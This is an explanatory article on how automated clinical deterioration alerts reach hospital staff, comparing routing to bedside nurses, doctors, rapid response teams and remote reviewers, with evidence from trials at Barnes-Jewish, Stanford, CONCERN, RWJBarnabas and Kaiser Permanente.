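# Who responds to automated clinical alerts: assigning responders, out-of-hours cover and accountability

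## How does an automated clinical alert reach a person?

An automated clinical alert is a message that a computer system sends when a patient's data or words suggest danger. Bedside monitors have sounded such alarms for decades. Newer systems calculate a risk score from the patient's record, monitor people at home through sensors and questionnaires, or scan what people type into a chatbot. With few exceptions, such as implanted defibrillators that can deliver a shock, these systems cannot treat anyone, so a person has to receive the alert, find out what is wrong and act. The process has seven steps: detection, routing, delivery, acknowledgement, assessment, action and closure.

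### From detection to closure

In this invented example, a 68-year-old man is on a surgical ward two days after a bowel operation. At 02:00 a healthcare assistant enters his vital signs in the electronic record: 24 breaths a minute, oxygen saturation of 93%, a pulse of 112, a temperature of 38.4 °C and normal blood pressure. He is awake and breathing air without extra oxygen. The software converts these readings into an early warning score, which estimates the risk that a patient is getting worse. On NEWS2, the score used across the NHS, he scores 7: two points each for breathing rate, oxygen saturation and pulse, and one for temperature. Four hours earlier he scored 2. Seven is the emergency threshold in the Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), so the software sends an alert.

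Detection worked here because the assistant took a full set of readings. If she had skipped the breathing rate, the score would have been 5, which calls for an urgent assessment but not for the emergency team. Difonzo (2019), in *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, reviewed 31 hospital studies and found that staff recorded breathing rate less often than any other vital sign, and only 14–17% of the time in most studies. Those studies stop at 2017, and electronic charts may have narrowed the gap since then but have not closed it. Vizient's *Improving patient safety*, which draws on incident reports from US hospitals, describes patients who went so long without vital signs being taken that they had no reliable score.

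Next the software has to choose a recipient. The International Electrotechnical Commission's technical report *Application of risk management for IT-networks incorporating medical devices* (2014) describes routing software that follows an assignment list set up by the hospital. If the list still shows the evening shift after it has ended, the alert goes to a nurse who has gone home. A 2009 count by Wong and colleagues found that 1,409 of 10,190 pages (14%) sent at two teaching hospitals over two months went to the wrong clinician. Gupta and Khanna (2016), in *Getting the (Right) Doctor, Right Away*, add that about 15% of the misdirected pages needed immediate action and about a third needed an answer within the hour. Their own hospital now ties each pager number to a role, and whoever starts a shift transfers that number to their own device.

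Delivery means only that the message arrives on a working device. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority's *Lessons from Event Reports* describes a nurse who noticed at about 10 p.m. one Sunday that her pager was not receiving alarms for a patient with an irregular heart rhythm. It had worked at 7. She sent test pages to the other nurses on her unit, and none arrived. The fault affected the whole hospital, but no other unit had noticed, and the pagers did not work again until 12:30. Staff cannot easily tell whether a pager is silent because the patients are well or because the link is down. IEC's *Amendment 2* (2020) to its standard for medical alarms therefore requires systems that guarantee delivery to raise a separate technical alarm when a link fails. Remote devices that cannot do this, such as one-way pagers, must carry a warning not to rely on them for alarms.

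A delivered alert may still go unread. Acknowledgement is a recorded sign that a named person has taken the alert on. IHE's *PCD Profile Alarm Communication Management Overview*, a specification for connecting alarm systems from different vendors, lists three signals that a device may send back: confirmation of delivery, a read receipt, and the user's choice to accept or reject the alert. Only acceptance counts as acknowledgement by this definition. IEC, however, uses "acknowledged" for an alarm whose sound someone has silenced, and "responsibility accepted" for one that someone has agreed to deal with. If the user neither accepts nor rejects the alert within a set period, the system records that nobody is responding, and the alert can move along a backup chain, the ordered list of people who get it next.

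The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, describes a case that went wrong at this step. The morning after a patient's operation, a technician watching heart monitors saw an abnormal trace that seemed to come from loose leads, as it had before. The technician phoned the nurse, as the protocol required, but could not reach her. The patient's heart then went into ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can kill.

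Suppose the surgical patient's nurse accepts the alert. She goes to the bed, repeats the readings, looks at the wound and asks about pain. Mistakes in assessment are mostly mistakes of judgement. Shearer and colleagues, as summarised by Difonzo, found that when bedside staff did not call the emergency team, it was most often because they believed they had the situation under control (51.8%).

She needs other people's help to act. At a score of 7, the Royal College of Physicians wants her to inform the medical team immediately, speaking to a specialist registrar (a doctor well into specialist training) or someone more senior. It also wants a team with critical care skills to assess the patient. If infection is the likely cause, NICE's *Managing suspected sepsis*, the guideline for England, gives staff one hour from calculating the score to give intravenous antibiotics. For this man the deadline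 is 03:00, but the registrar may be in the operating theatre until 04:00.

An alert should be closed only when the danger has passed or a clinician has decided that nothing more needs doing. IEC gives an example in which a sensor detects low oxygen, the first clinician declines the alarm, and the second accepts it and turns up the patient's oxygen. The reading then recovers and the alarm ends. An early warning score, however, does not clear until someone takes a new set of readings. If a nurse marks the alert as done after telephoning the registrar, it disappears from the screen before the patient has been treated.

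### The first responder, the responsible clinician and the two halves of the system

The nurse in this example is the first responder, whose role is to receive the alert first and assess it. The responsible clinician is in charge of the patient's treatment, here the surgeon and, overnight, the registrar covering for the surgeon. The nurse can give oxygen, repeat the readings and call for help, but in most hospitals she cannot decide to reopen the wound. Passing the case to someone with more skill, authority or time is called escalation.

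The two roles are split the same way outside the ward. In Australia and New Zealand, cardiac physiologists (technical specialists, not doctors) are the first to handle most alerts from implanted heart devices, according to *Utilization and implementation of remote monitoring of cardiac implantable electronic devices*. In the United States, physician assistants or nurse practitioners do this.

In an emergency, a hospital's rapid response system links the staff who recognise that a patient is getting worse with those who respond. The "afferent limb" is the ward staff who take measurements, notice the deterioration and call for help. The "efferent limb" is the rapid response team, which has critical care skills and comes to the patient. Liverpool Hospital in Sydney set up the first such team in 1989. An automated alert helps with the steps before the call, but somebody still has to make it.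 In nine studies in Difonzo's review, staff called late or not at all for between 21% and 57% of patients who already met the written criteria for calling. Part of the reason is that staff defer to the responsible clinician. In a survey of Canadian nurses, 76% said they would alert the patient's physician before calling the team.

In a study from the same review, Tirkkonen and colleagues compared ordinary wards with wards that had automated monitoring. The automated wards documented vital signs far more completely (96% against 74%), but failures to call the team were also more common there (81% against 53%). Some of that difference is probably an artefact, because a failure counts only if the record shows that the patient met the criteria, so a ward that records more will also appear to miss more. Even so, the extra readings did not lead to the extra calls that they should have.

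### How much time an alert leaves

On a hospital ward, staff have minutes to a few hours to respond to a warning sign. *What Evidence is Available on Rapid Response Systems Across Europe?* cites a finding that 59.4% of patients had at least one abnormal vital sign between one and four hours before a cardiac arrest. Only 13.4% had a severely abnormal one, so the early warning is usually mild, and a busy nurse could reasonably attend to something else first.

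Guidelines set explicit time limits for responding to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. NICE sets a one-hour limit for giving antibiotics to patients at high risk, and says a clinician trained in acute illness should review patients at moderate risk (a score of 5 or 6) within an hour. The international Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2026 guidance, summarised in the review *Sepsis*, also sets a one-hour limit for septic shock and probable sepsis, and allows three hours when sepsis is only possible and the patient is not in shock.

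Response times vary much more widely in home monitoring. NHS England's *Virtual wards enabled by technology* describes a virtual ward as a substitute for acute inpatient care. Patients enter readings in an app or wear a sensor, the data feed a dashboard, and the clinical team gets an alert when a reading leaves the agreed range. Because these patients would otherwise be in hospital, the team has to respond within hours for an alert to be useful. Programmes for long-term illness can be far slower. *Describing digital nursing work in a remote patient monitoring application* covers a Norwegian project for people with heart failure or colorectal cancer that asked nurses to respond to safety flags within a week. The same red flag can therefore mean a response within hours or within a week, and patients cannot tell which applies unless the service explains it.

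Pacemakers and implanted defibrillators typically send their data once a day. Clinics sort the resulting alerts into red (a shock, a failing battery, a possible broken lead) and yellow (a slow drift in some measurement). The international standard is to respond to red alerts within one business day, because most clinics cannot respond around the clock (Varma, 2023, *Highlights from the 2023 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS expert consensus statement*). A clinic can therefore leave a red alert from Friday evening until Monday and still meet the standard. Patients are supposed to learn at the outset that the monitoring is not an emergency service.

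Some of these devices also estimate the risk of worsening heart failure, where the timescale is even longer. One such index, HeartLogic, signals a raised risk over roughly the next 34 days (Calvanese, D'Amore and colleagues, 2026, *Integrating remote CIED monitoring into heart failure care*). In one study that used it, clinicians assessed alerts within three days.

Consumer products have the least settled arrangements. A smartwatch may detect a hard fall or an irregular pulse, and a chatbot company's software may flag a message about suicide. Someone lying injured or about to take an overdose needs help within minutes, while someone who feels well but has an irregular pulse can usually wait days for an appointment. The first responder is often the user or a relative. *A Community-in-the-Loop Approach to Smart Home Monitoring for Aging in Place* evaluates a project for older people that emailed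 the participant first, sent a text message after an hour without a reply, and then messaged a chosen support person. Only then did a community health worker call. That sequence suits a change in sleeping habits but is far too slow for a stroke.

### Sensitivity, positive predictive value and alert fatigue

Two numbers describe how well an alert system picks out the right patients. Sensitivity is the share of real deteriorations that trigger an alert. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that a real deterioration follows. Suppose a system sends 100 alerts in a month, and 15 of them concern patients who really are deteriorating. Another 5 patients deteriorate without any alert. Then:

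- sensitivity = 15 ÷ (15 + 5) = 75%
- positive predictive value = 15 ÷ (15 + 85) = 15%

Software that sends 85 false alarms can still be accurate for most stable patients. If the hospital had 2,000 patients that month, 1,980 of them stayed stable, and the system correctly sent no alert for 1,895 of them, nearly 96%. False alarms outnumber real ones because stable patients outnumber deteriorating ones by 99 to 1. In a sicker group, with 40 deteriorations among 2,000 patients, the same system would send about 30 true alerts and 84 false ones, which raises the positive predictive value to 26%. A developer's figure from one hospital may therefore not hold in another.

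Neither number measures whether the alert was useful. A true alert gives a nurse no new information if she is already treating the patient, and the IEC classes alarms about conditions staff already know about as not actionable. A useful alert may also be recorded as false if a nurse responds early and the patient recovers.

At a positive predictive value of 15%, responders make between five and six wasted trips for each real one. A nurse who answers ten alerts in a row has about a one in five chance (0.85 to the power of 10) of finding nothing wrong at any of the ten beds. Each trip takes her away from another patient who may need her more. After that experience, it is fairly reasonable for her to respond more slowly, and doing so need not be careless. But she cannot tell which alerts are real until she reaches the bed, so she also responds more slowly to real deteriorations.

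The IEC defines alert fatigue, or alarm fatigue in the older literature, as a situation in which frequent alarms desensitise the person who should respond, who may then react late, inadequately or not at all. Most of the evidence comes from intensive care, where fewer than 23% of alarms are actionable, according to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites a survey in which 93% of nurses reported that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. A nurse interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* described a colleague who had her back to a patient when his blood pressure dropped. Someone had silenced the blood pressure alarm. The patient survived but recovered poorly.

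These are self-reports from units where alarms sound all day, and a ward nurse who gets a handful of score alerts per shift may react differently. The obvious remedy is a higher threshold, but that would miss more patients. If the invented system sent only 40 alerts, 12 of them real, its positive predictive value would double to 30%, but its sensitivity would fall from 75% to 60%, with 8 patients missed instead of 5. Whether the higher threshold is better depends on how much faster people respond to 40 alerts than to 100.

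## Should alerts go to the patient's own nurse and doctor?

The surgical patient's nurse is the obvious person to alert at 02:00. She may have looked after him since the evening, in which case she could tell whether his pain has worsened since ten. She is a minute from his bed, and she will repeat the readings and give any antibiotics the registrar prescribes. A team from elsewhere would have to learn his history from the chart or from her. The evidence so far suggests that alerting bedside staff can help patients, but the best results come from hospitals where the doctor also saw the warning instead of depending on a nurse to phone.

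Nurses are also a practical choice because they open patients' charts so often, which is why one emergency department sent its sepsis alerts to them. According to *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, a doctor in such a department may have 15 to 20 patients and may never open the chart where the message is waiting. The nurses passed about 55% of the alerts on to the doctors and spared them the rest. The evaluation found lower mortality, and patients whose nurse had passed on the alert were more likely to get antibiotics in time. But nurses presumably passed on the alerts about patients who looked sickest, and some of those patients would have got prompt antibiotics anyway.

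The main argument against sending alerts to the patient's own nurse and doctor is that an alert gives them no more time or skill. A nurse who missed the deterioration because she had too many patients will still have too many when the alert arrives. She usually cannot prescribe, so she has to persuade a doctor, often a junior one, who may then have to disturb a senior. Some hospitals add more steps. *General ward nurses detection and response to clinical deterioration in three hospitals* describes one Kenyan hospital where a ward nurse had to call the nurse covering the whole hospital, who then called the doctor.

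### A page to the charge nurse

In 2011, Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis tried the simplest arrangement, in which the software paged one nurse, who decided how to respond. In *A Trial of a Real-Time Alert for Clinical Deterioration*, Bailey, Chen and colleagues (2013) paired eight general medical wards by their expected number of alerts and randomly chose one ward in each pair to receive them. On the other four wards, the software stored its alerts without showing them to anyone, so the researchers could compare patients whose alert reached a nurse with similar patients whose alert did not.

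Day and night, the alerts went to the pager of the charge nurse, who runs the ward for that shift. The researchers thought charge nurses were best placed to make the first assessment, especially in the evening, when fewer doctors were around. The nurse was supposed to examine the patient and then tell the responsible doctor, or call the rapid response team if the patient was already clearly getting worse.

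The software was reasonably good at finding sick patients. Of the patients who triggered an alert, 15.2% later went to intensive care and 10.4% died, compared with 2.9% and 1.2% of patients who did not. The median alert came 25.5 hours before a transfer to intensive care and 8 hours before a death, which left plenty of time to phone someone about the patient.

None of this measurably changed patients' outcomes. On the wards that received alerts, 16% of the 1,194 alerted patients went to intensive care and 11% died. On the control wards, the figures were 14% and 10% of 1,159 patients, and neither difference was statistically significant. The true effect on the death rate among alerted patients could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about 2 percentage points to a rise of about 3, so a small benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely. Among all patients on the wards, alerted or not,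 the death rates were almost identical (2.25% and 2.24%).

Bailey and colleagues suggest that the alert failed because it relied on nurses to telephone doctors and came with no specific treatment for the patient. They did not check whether the nurses called or whether the doctors changed anything afterwards, so either step could have failed. They also suggest that the charge nurses may have learned nothing new from the page, or may not have changed their minds because of it. An excess of alerts is a less likely explanation, because the researchers set the threshold to produce only one or two per ward per day. In their next trial, *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, the group sent the alerts to a rapid response nurse instead.

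### Why ward staff do not call

Interviews with hospital staff help explain what may have gone wrong between the pager alert and the doctor. *Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate* (O'Neill, Clyne and colleagues, 2021) combined 18 interview and observation studies from seven countries, with 599 participants. Most of the studies concern early warning scores and the criteria for calling a rapid response team. The search for studies ended in February 2018.

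Eight of the studies mentioned staff shortages. In six, people also hesitated to call the response team because they thought it was too busy, and team members sometimes encouraged that belief by talking about their workload when they arrived. Some staff did not know whom to call or how ill a patient had to be before they should call. One surgical trainee or nurse in a London study complained that there was no fixed framework for reaching a senior colleague.

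Fear was just as common. Nurses worried about looking stupid, or expected the team to tell them off for wasting its time, for example by calling too early. Often they had good reason. Eight studies described rude or dismissive responders, and nurses who had been asked why they called were less willing to call again. In several hospitals, the patient's own doctors also reprimanded nurses for bypassing them and calling the team.

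Some staff doubted that the patient was ill enough to call for help, while others trusted their own judgement over the score and, like many of the staff in Shearer's study, thought they could manage without help. Staff also trust scores less when a patient's readings are always abnormal, as in chronic lung disease. Nurses caring for these patients either call constantly or learn to ignore the score.

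The most junior staff were the least protected from blame. Healthcare assistants in three studies described reporting a bad reading to a senior colleague who did nothing, and then being blamed when the patient collapsed. In Singapore, enrolled nurses wanted a written record that they had told the nurse in charge.

The same review also contains evidence in favour of scores. In nine studies, staff said a score or calling rule gave them permission to escalate across ranks and professions. One British nurse found a score useful when she phoned in the middle of the night to a doctor she had never met, because the doctor couldn't know how good her judgement was. Others called to protect themselves from blame. Junior doctors in Ireland resented this, and one said that some nurses rang anyone and then regarded their job as done.

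These accounts describe why people hesitate to call, but not how often each reason stops them. They suggest that paging the charge nurse tackles the wrong part of the problem. The nurse finds out sooner that the patient is at risk, but still has to ring a doctor who has not seen the alert and may not welcome the call. Ireland changed its national guideline partly because of this review. If the ward doctor does not respond as the protocol requires, the nurse in charge should now go directly to the consultant, the senior doctor responsible for the patient.

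### Alerting the nurse and the doctor together

Stanford's hospital identified a similar problem. When staff disagreed about how ill a patient was, nurses and other non-physicians often did not feel able to act, according to Stanford Medicine's *Using AI and Collaborative Workflows to Predict and Prevent Clinical Deterioration* (2023). The project team therefore wanted both physicians and non-physicians to see a warning, and to talk whether or not they agreed with it.

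The hospital used the Epic Deterioration Index, a score from 0 to 100 built into its electronic record. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes from 31 clinical measures. When a patient's score reached 65, their nurse and covering doctors got a message on their phones. The nurse and the charge nurse then assessed the patient. Within two hours, the nurse and a doctor had to hold a short structured discussion, in person or by phone, which Stanford calls a huddle. A checklist covered the likely reason for deterioration and what to do about it. The rules did not require any particular treatment. Shieh, Smith and Westphal's *AI and Collaborative Workflows Predict and Prevent Clinical Deterioration* lists options including new orders, a critical care consultation, a transfer, a discussion of the patient's goals, or continued monitoring.

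Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, evaluated the scheme on four general medical units without randomisation. They used regression discontinuity, which compares patients just below and just above a fixed threshold, in this case a score of 65. A patient whose score peaks at 64 is about as ill as one whose score peaks at 66, but only the second triggers an alert. The researchers plotted the rate of bad outcomes against patients' highest scores and fitted one line below 65 and another above it. A sudden drop in the rate at the threshold is probably caused by the alert and the response to it.

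Of 9,938 patients, 963 had a highest score within 7 points of the threshold. For patients at the threshold, the alert reduced the risk of an escalation (a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest) by an estimated 10.4 percentage points. Stanford Medicine (2024) has described this as a 10.4% decrease, which would usually be a much smaller reduction.

The method passed the obvious checks. Patients' age and other illnesses did not change abruptly at the threshold score of 65, and the researchers found no significant drop when they repeated the analysis on patients whose scores were calculated without alerting staff. But the estimate is very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 20.1 percentage points to one of 0.8, so the true effect could be very large or close to zero. When the researchers also included patients whose scores were more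 than 9 points from the threshold, the interval contained zero.

There was no detectable effect on deaths. The estimate was a fall of 0.4 points, but the interval, from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 5.6, is too wide to rule out either benefit or harm.

Rapid response calls and transfers to intensive care are staff decisions, so they can become less frequent even if patients' illnesses take the same course. If a huddle brings a doctor to the bed, for example, the nurse may no longer need to call the team. That may still be better care, but fewer calls or transfers are weaker evidence than fewer deaths would be. The result also applies only to patients near the threshold. Gallo and colleagues point out that staff may already have noticed patients with much higher scores, and that there may be little to prevent in those with much lower ones.

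In practice, nurses did most of the responding. Staff followed the procedure about 70% of the time during the pilot, and a nurse took part in every completed huddle, whereas doctors hardly ever documented theirs. In a survey of 19 residents (doctors in specialist training), half said they responded to an alert by contacting the nurse or going to the bedside. The other half took no personal action, although 64% said the nurse had also contacted them. Nurses were much keener on the tool, and nearly 90% of the 30 who answered a separate survey said it changed how they cared for patients. Bedside nurses checked flagged patients more often, and charge nurses rearranged assignments to give their nurses more time for these patients.

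Doctors often objected that the alert added nothing to what they already knew. Stanford Medicine replied that they often knew the patient was at risk but still had not taken the steps that should follow. This seems to me the project's most useful finding, though it rests on staff feedback rather than measurement.

### Showing the whole team that a nurse is worried

CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs) calculates an hourly risk score of green, yellow or red from patterns in how nurses chart. Nurses who are uneasy about a patient take readings more often and at unusual hours, and they add comments to the chart. Other staff rarely look at those comments, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*. The nurse may learn little from a red score, because her own behaviour helped to produce it, but the doctor finds out that she is worried before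 she calls.

Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* says the score was meant for the entire care team, and particularly to give doctors and nurses the same picture of the patient. Descriptions of the system emphasize communication and awareness, and do not mention a compulsory huddle like Stanford's.

The trial, published in April 2025, randomised 74 hospital units in two health systems on the US East Coast and covered 60,893 hospital stays. NEJM Journal Watch gives the death rates as 0.55% with the score and 0.95% without it, or one death fewer for every 250 patients. After statistical adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital was 35.6% lower, and Liu reports a confidence interval of 22% to 47%. Hospital stays were also about 11% shorter. This is by far the strongest evidence that a warning shown to a patient's own staff can save lives. The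 effect is remarkably large for a coloured indicator, and a second trial elsewhere would make it easier to believe.

Casey (2025), in *How AI Uses Nurses' Expertise to Detect Patient Deterioration Earlier in Hospitals*, also reports a 12% increase in the number of patients who left hospital alive. This figure may refer to how quickly patients went home. It cannot be a rise in the share who survived, because more than 99% did in both groups.

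However, unanticipated transfers to intensive care rose by about 25%. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, had listed such transfers among the bad outcomes that the system should reduce. The rise is now explained as staff recognising the danger sooner and moving patients in time, which is plausible because deaths fell. But transfers alone are a poor measure of whether an alert works, since a fall in transfers counted as success at Stanford and a rise counts as success here.

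### Was it the recipient, the conversation or the model?

Stanford's alerts seemed to help and those in St Louis did not, but a better model does not explain the difference. Stanford's own test of the index found that only one in five flagged patients had an event in the following 6 to 18 hours, and that the alert missed four out of five events. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared several scores on 362,926 hospital stays, and the index did worse than NEWS, which a nurse can work out by hand. The St Louis software had a similar share of false alarms and gave long warnings. CONCERN's model may explain more of its results, since it detects a worry that other staff would otherwise not see. Casey reports that it predicted deterioration up to 42 hours earlier than usual methods. But nobody has tested the same display with a different model.

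A compulsory conversation does not seem essential either, if CONCERN worked without one. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* provides similar evidence from a Korean trial. All staff could see a risk score in the record, with no mandatory response and no extra personnel, and the wards had fewer cardiac arrests and deaths. The trial was not randomised, so other differences between the groups may explain part of this. Patients also did worse when staff took longer to act or responded to fewer alerts, which suggests that someone still has to act on the score. A huddle is one way to make sure that happens, and it may matter more when the doctor thinks the alert adds nothing new.

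The remaining difference is who receives the alert. In St Louis the doctor heard about an alert only if the charge nurse rang. At Stanford, in the CONCERN units and in Korea, doctors could see the warning themselves. I find this difference the most convincing, because it removes the step that emerged as hardest in the interviews, which was the nurse having to prove to a sceptical doctor that there is a problem.

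The emergency department's sepsis alert doesn't fit this view easily, since it went to nurses and still seemed to work. But it named a condition with a standard urgent treatment, so a nurse who phoned a doctor could ask for something specific, whereas the St Louis nurses could report only that a patient was at risk. Bailey's explanation, that the St Louis alert lacked a specific treatment, is consistent with both results. The studies also differ in many other ways, including the hospitals, the patients and more than a decade of change in how staff use electronic records, and any of these could explain part of the difference in results.

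Half of Stanford's residents did nothing themselves in response to the alert, so it shouldn't go only to doctors. Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, had planned to send Stanford's alerts only to doctors at first, then add nurses one unit at a time. This would have shown how much the nurses contribute. The 2024 evaluation covers only alerts sent to both doctors and nurses, and it does not separate the effect of the alert from that of the huddle.

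Even the joint version depends on both people being free, which the surgical patient's registrar may not be until 04:00.

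## Should alerts go to a response team or a remote reviewer instead?

A hospital can avoid depending on a busy ward nurse or registrar by sending the alert to someone whose main job is to respond. Some hospitals message the rapid response team directly, and a team member goes to the patient. Others use a remote reviewer, usually a nurse, who reads the chart on a screen and decides whether to alert the team. A large study of each arrangement found fewer deaths, but neither was randomised. A randomised trial of alerts to a response team found no fall in deaths, though it was too small to rule one out.

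### A message straight to the team

If the hospital staffs a response team overnight, the surgical patient's 02:00 alert would go to the team nurse's phone. She would walk to the ward, repeat the readings with his own nurse and examine him. If she suspected an infection, the team's doctor could prescribe antibiotics without waiting for the registrar. The team would then decide whether he could stay on the ward with more frequent checks or needed intensive care. His own nurse would not have to judge whether he was ill enough to justify a call, a decision over which staff in the interview studies often hesitated.

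Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis tested sending alerts to a response team in 2013, after its trial of paging the charge nurse had shown no benefit. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* reports that the new trial used the same algorithm and again ran on eight medical wards. The software randomly assigned each patient who triggered an alert to one of two groups. For 286 patients, it messaged the response team's nurse, who had no other clinical duties and had instructions to respond within 20 minutes. For the other 285, it stored the alert without showing it to anyone.

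The nurse first checked the patient with a manual early warning score, then talked to the team's doctor or the patient's own doctor. A checklist prompted the team to discuss the goals of care and to consider drugs, tests and immediate support such as oxygen or fluids.

The rates of intensive care admission and death were almost the same in both groups. In the alert group, 17.8% of patients went to intensive care, compared with 18.2% of the controls, and 7.3% died, compared with 7.7%. But patients in the alert group went home sooner, after an average of 8.4 days instead of 9.4.

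One possible reason is that the visits changed treatment very little. The response nurse called the patient's own doctor for 28.7% of the alert group, compared with 19.6% of the controls, and more patients in the alert group started oxygen monitoring. Most other treatments were about equally common in the two groups, but new antibiotics were less common in the alert group (32.2% against 42.5%), and the researchers could not explain why. The alerts also came early, a median of 27 hours before a transfer to intensive care, so a nurse who arrived within 20 minutes may often have found a patient who did not yet need anything.

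The control group was also getting fairly good care. Ward staff called the team themselves for 16.5% of control patients within a day of the hidden alert. Calls from these wards had more than tripled since the hospital introduced the team in 2009, so the alerts had less to add.

The trial was also small, with 571 alerted patients. The researchers chose its size to detect a fall in intensive care transfers from 20% to 12%, which would have been a very large effect. For deaths, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% lower odds to about 76% higher odds. A trial would need nearly 14,000 alerted patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a 16% reduction in a death rate of 7.7%. The trial is therefore weak evidence against sending alerts to a response team, especially if the benefit is modest.

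### Eleven hospitals in New Jersey

A much larger evaluation appeared in *NEJM AI* in July 2026. RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, used the same Epic Deterioration Index as Stanford but sent the alerts to the rapid response team. The group chose this team over the bedside nurse and the attending doctor to limit administrative work and avoid delays, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

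The software sorts patients into green, yellow and red bands. When a score reaches the red band, at about 60, members of the response team get a text with the main reason for the alert. The software doesn't send the text if the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours (Pennic, 2026, *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*).

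Nahass, Hanna and colleagues compared patients in the red band treated before the system started at 11 hospitals with those treated after, 23,132 in all. According to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, deaths in hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6% and response team activations rose from 25.3% to 37.5% of stays, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

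After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of death were 18% lower (odds ratio 0.82), which is a smaller change than 18% fewer deaths. From a starting death rate of 23.1%, that is a fall to about 19.8%. Differences between the patients treated before and after therefore probably explain roughly a quarter of the raw fall.

A before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of everything else that changed. As part of the same programme, RWJBarnabas trained its staff, put alerts in the electronic record and drew attention to deterioration generally. It was also completing its move to Epic's records system, which it expected to finish in October 2024. Any of these changes, or a general improvement in hospital care, could have reduced deaths.

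The investigators therefore checked patients whose scores stayed just below the threshold. These patients were nearly as ill and were treated in the same hospitals by the same newly trained staff, but their scores did not trigger a message to the team. If care had improved for everyone, their odds of death should have fallen too. The odds hardly changed (odds ratio 0.99), which is good evidence that a general improvement was not the main explanation.

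But the check does not show that it mattered who got the message. Staff had learned that a red score was serious, and ward nurses and doctors could see one in the record and act on it before the team arrived. The training and record alerts, introduced at the same time, may therefore have helped red patients much more than yellow ones. To test whether the recipient mattered, some hospitals would have had to send the message to ward staff instead and keep everything else the same.

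The size of the effect is another reason to doubt that the team's extra visits explain all of it. For every 100 high-risk stays, there were about 12 more team activations and, after adjustment, about 3 fewer deaths. To produce the whole benefit, the extra visits would have had to save more than one in four of the patients visited, which is hard to believe. More likely, the team also saw some patients earlier than it otherwise would have, or ward staff did more themselves.

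Pennic writes that the study "proved" early evaluation can reverse deterioration on the ward. Xi (2026) more accurately describes the finding as an association in the title, *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*. Rutgers Health credits the combination of education, awareness, record alerts and team notifications, and quotes a senior investigator who attributes the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm".

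### Messages to the team and the ward together

A hospital can send alerts to both the ward and the response team. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) studied two medical wards in a UK hospital where abnormal vital signs set off pagers carried by both the ward nurses and the response team. The message gave the bed, the score and how the score had changed.

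The death rate fell from 8.1% of 2,139 patients before the system to 6.5% of 2,263 afterwards, and cardiac arrests fell from 14 to 2. Treatment changed noticeably, unlike in St Louis. The share of team notifications followed by antibiotics rose from 47.4% to 60.5%, and drugs to open the airways also became more common.

The hospital introduced new monitors that calculated scores automatically at the same time, and some patients wore wireless sensors, so better measurement may explain part of the improvement. More patients also had orders not to attempt resuscitation. Such orders reduce the number of recorded cardiac arrests without preventing any deaths, so the fall in deaths is the more convincing result, though it was barely statistically significant.

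The Mount Sinai Hospital in New York also used both routes. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a non-randomised study of 2,740 patients on four units. Alerts went either to the patient's nurses and doctors or to a response team of intensive care physicians, while a comparison group's alerts stayed hidden. Patients whose alerts reached staff were 43% more likely to have their care escalated and were also less likely to die within 30 days. The pandemic ended the study early. The study mainly compared alerts with no alerts, so it provides little evidence about which recipient was better.

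Mount Sinai later simplified the arrangement. On its stepdown units, for patients who need closer monitoring than a general ward provides, intensive care doctors now visit the 15 patients with the highest scores each day and advise the staff treating them. This fixes the workload in advance and interrupts nobody. But a patient who gets worse an hour after the round may wait until the next day unless the unit's staff notice.

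### A nurse who screens the alerts first

Kaiser Permanente Northern California, which owns 21 hospitals, sends its automated alerts to a remote nurse rather than directly to the response team. Its system, the Advance Alert Monitor, estimates every hour how likely each patient is to die on the ward or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care in the next 12 hours. It sends an alert when the risk reaches 8%. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) reports that this threshold produces about one new alert a day for every 35 patients and catches about half of all deteriorations.

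The alert then goes through these steps:

1. A specially trained nurse, who covers many hospitals from a remote site, sees the alert and reads the patient's chart. Ward staff do not see the score.
2. If the chart supports the alert, the remote nurse contacts the hospital's rapid response nurse, and they review the case together.
3. The response nurse assesses the patient and consults the patient's doctor.
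4. The doctor decides what to do, which may mean urgent treatment, a transfer to intensive care or a palliative care consultation.
5. The remote nurse checks the record later to make sure the assessment took place.

Kaiser had tried a simpler version at two pilot hospitals, where clinicians could see the scores themselves on a dashboard. It switched to remote nurses partly to protect ward staff from alert fatigue. When a remote nurse recognises a false alarm from the chart, she spends a few minutes on it and nobody has to go to the bedside.

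AHRQ's *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023) says the response nurse has three hours from the alert to assess the patient, consult the doctor and document it. For the surgical patient, that window would end at 05:00, two hours after his deadline for antibiotics. Three hours is reasonable for a forecast made 12 hours ahead, but a hospital with this system still needs a faster route for patients who are already seriously ill.

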